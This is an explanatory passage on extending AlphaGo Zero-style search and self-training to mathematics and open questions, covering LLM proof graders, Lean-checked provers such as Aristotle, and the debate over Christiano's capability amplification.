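The best evidence for the system comes from competitions. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs, ran 64 analyses of each and rewrote the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed every analysis. Mathematicians then marked the best proof. They gave full marks on five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The grader's approval was therefore good evidence that a proof was correct on problems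 of this kind, which have fairly short solutions that experts can check against a known answer. The system still could not solve the hardest olympiad problems.

### How far graders agree with experts

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as graders. They took correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors that should each carry a known point deduction, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts marked each one from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical 58% of the time and within one point 85% of the time.

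The usual measure of agreement between graders is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The experts reached 0.76 with each other, and no model came as close to the human marks. Even the experts' agreement was well short of perfect, so a grader trained on one expert's marks learns some of that expert's quirks. Marking proofs only as right or wrong is easier, and Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement for competitions that do so.

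Search can improve a grade without changing the model. In Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader, the model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible marks. It then repeatedly picks a mark and rates how fair it is, returning more often to marks with high ratings or few visits, much as tree search chooses moves. This raised kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier grader and cut grading error by 14%. The ratings still come from the same model, so the method steadies the model's judgement but gives it no new information about the proof.

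*DeepSeekMath-V2* ran a large model many times per proof, which is too slow for many training runs. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small prover that learned from another language model's scores. Its developers compared graders on speed and agreement with people, and chose the smaller and faster GPT-OSS-20B.

Results from university teaching are less encouraging. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants who marked the same work in a proof-based course, but the assistants found the model's comments useful on submissions with major errors. This pattern is awkward for training, because a strong prover makes few major errors and the labels on its proofs depend on the grader catching small ones.

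Experts grading essays and research plans have no marking scheme as definite as an olympiad's. Molfetta and colleagues mention a recent system, SCOPE, in which one model sets open-ended tasks, another answers them using retrieved documents, and a judge model scores the answers against rubrics. Learning the real outcome of a research plan requires carrying it out, which can take months and produces a single label.

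### Reasoning in prose and checking in Lean

In mathematics, developers can combine the flexibility of ordinary language with the reliability of a proof assistant. For example, the prover Aristotle plans a proof in prose, splits it into lemmas and proves them in Lean. In expert iteration, planning in prose strengthens the expert without changing the verifier.

*Aristotle* describes the prose stage as noisy, typically with gaps in the argument and errors in the formal lemmas. Most of these errors do no lasting harm. If a lemma is false, the search may prove its negation, and the system can drop it. If a lemma doesn't match the prose, the system can still prove it in Lean, and the lemma either helps with the main theorem or wastes some time. Only the statement of the main theorem has to match the original problem.

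When an attempt fails, either the strategy was wrong or the lemmas were too large for the search. The instructions for revising the plan tell the model to consider both. After a round of failures on the main problem and its lemmas, Aristotle also retrains on records of those searches and tries again, so a technique that worked on one lemma can help with another. Harmonic's team reports that this retraining solved hard problems the original model had not solved with the same amount of search.

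The formal stage can also catch errors that people have missed. During its development Aristotle found subtle mistakes in a popular textbook.

Subgoal methods such as Prover Agent's, which split a theorem into lemmas and attempt each separately, rely on the same division of labour. But formal checking does not always cover everything a system produces. Only some of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs, so someone has to read the arguments in the others line by line.

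The mixed route needs a formal language for stating the problem and a library that covers the subject. Much of mathematics has both or could acquire them, but questions about housing policy have neither.

### Amplifying human judgement

Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019, first posted in October 2017) proposed a way to use the loop on questions of this sort. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero interested him because its policy network learns to predict the result of a slower process, the search.

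He suggested replacing the search with repeated use of the model. Suppose a city asks whether to replace an old bridge. A model that can handle only small questions might separately assess the steel's condition, the cost of repairs and the effect on traffic, and combine the results. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer in one step, so that it can answer parts of larger questions.

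| AlphaGo Zero | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Policy network | Model that answers small questions |
| Tree search guided by the network | Many calls to the model, combined |
| Training on the search's choices | Training to give the combined answer directly |
| Rules that decide who won | No counterpart |

Christiano hoped that if the starting model has good intentions and each round preserves them, the final system will be both capable and well-intentioned. He did not think tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would preserve those intentions, but he thought letting a model think for longer might.

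The last row of the table is the weak point. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that in Go "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

AlphaGo Zero gets real results from finished self-play games, which label its training data. Such labels were also enough for MuZero. Christiano's post describes AlphaGo Zero's search as playing games out to see who wins, but the LessWrong user fig noted that it does not do this. Amplification would therefore need an equivalent of the final score in its training data, and good reasoning inside each answer would not replace it.

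Another commenter, Gurkenglas, replied that amplification is also grounded, because the chain of questions has to end with someone who answers without help. Steiner agreed that this holds when collecting training data. But a game has a winner even if both players move at random, and the model gets no such signal when it consults copies of itself.

Training a model on its own most common answer shows what can happen without such a signal. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that did this on simple mathematics problems with no answer key. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, taking the most common answer from many attempts produces a correct label, and training on it improves the model. If the percentages are swapped, the label is wrong and training reinforces the mistake.

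Supporters of amplification can accept this limit. They do not expect the process to do better than a sensible person with unlimited time to think, and they argue that such a person would answer most important questions well enough. The main dispute is whether many short pieces of work can replace that long deliberation. Some questions, like the one about the bridge, divide easily, but others may require an idea that nobody can explain to a person who sees only one piece.

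A commenter called Ofer raised a separate doubt about the training step. He argued that even if every amplified answer is good, a network trained to imitate them can behave differently on questions it has not seen. Neumann and Gros measured a similar effect in Connect Four, where networks were less accurate on positions that their own games rarely reached. Wei Dai pointed to proposals for training against worst cases, but Ofer doubted that systems built under such restrictions could keep up with unrestricted ones. He guessed that there was only a 30% chance of building a safe system of this kind in no more than ten times as long as an ordinary one would take.

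### Which parts of the method carry over

Search can still produce useful labels when the check is incomplete. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions and trained two copies of a model, one on a human solution to each question and the other on a solution the model had written itself, with an answer that matched the answer key. The model's own solutions worked better, even with only one per question. The researchers suggest that the model learns more easily from these solutions because they are closer to what it would naturally write.

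Problems at the edge of a model's ability are valuable here too. After one round of training, Singh and colleagues' model improved at every level of difficulty, but most on questions it had previously answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. As in theorem proving, developers have to keep supplying questions in the useful range, because an answer key or a grader does not produce them.

Without an exact verifier, labels are no longer guaranteed to stay correct as problems get harder. Suppose a question depends on eight smaller answers, all of which must be right, and a model independently gets each one right 95% of the time. Its combined answer is then right 66% of the time. If a larger question depends on eight such combined answers, the model gets it right only about 4% of the time. In a formal proof with eight lemmas, Lean would reject the wrong attempts, so they would only require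 more search.

Repetition can make up for some of this. If the model answers every question three times and takes the majority answer, it is right about 94% of the time at the first level and 93% at the second, assuming the three attempts fail independently. But attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same questions, and training on the majority answer makes them more alike in the next round.
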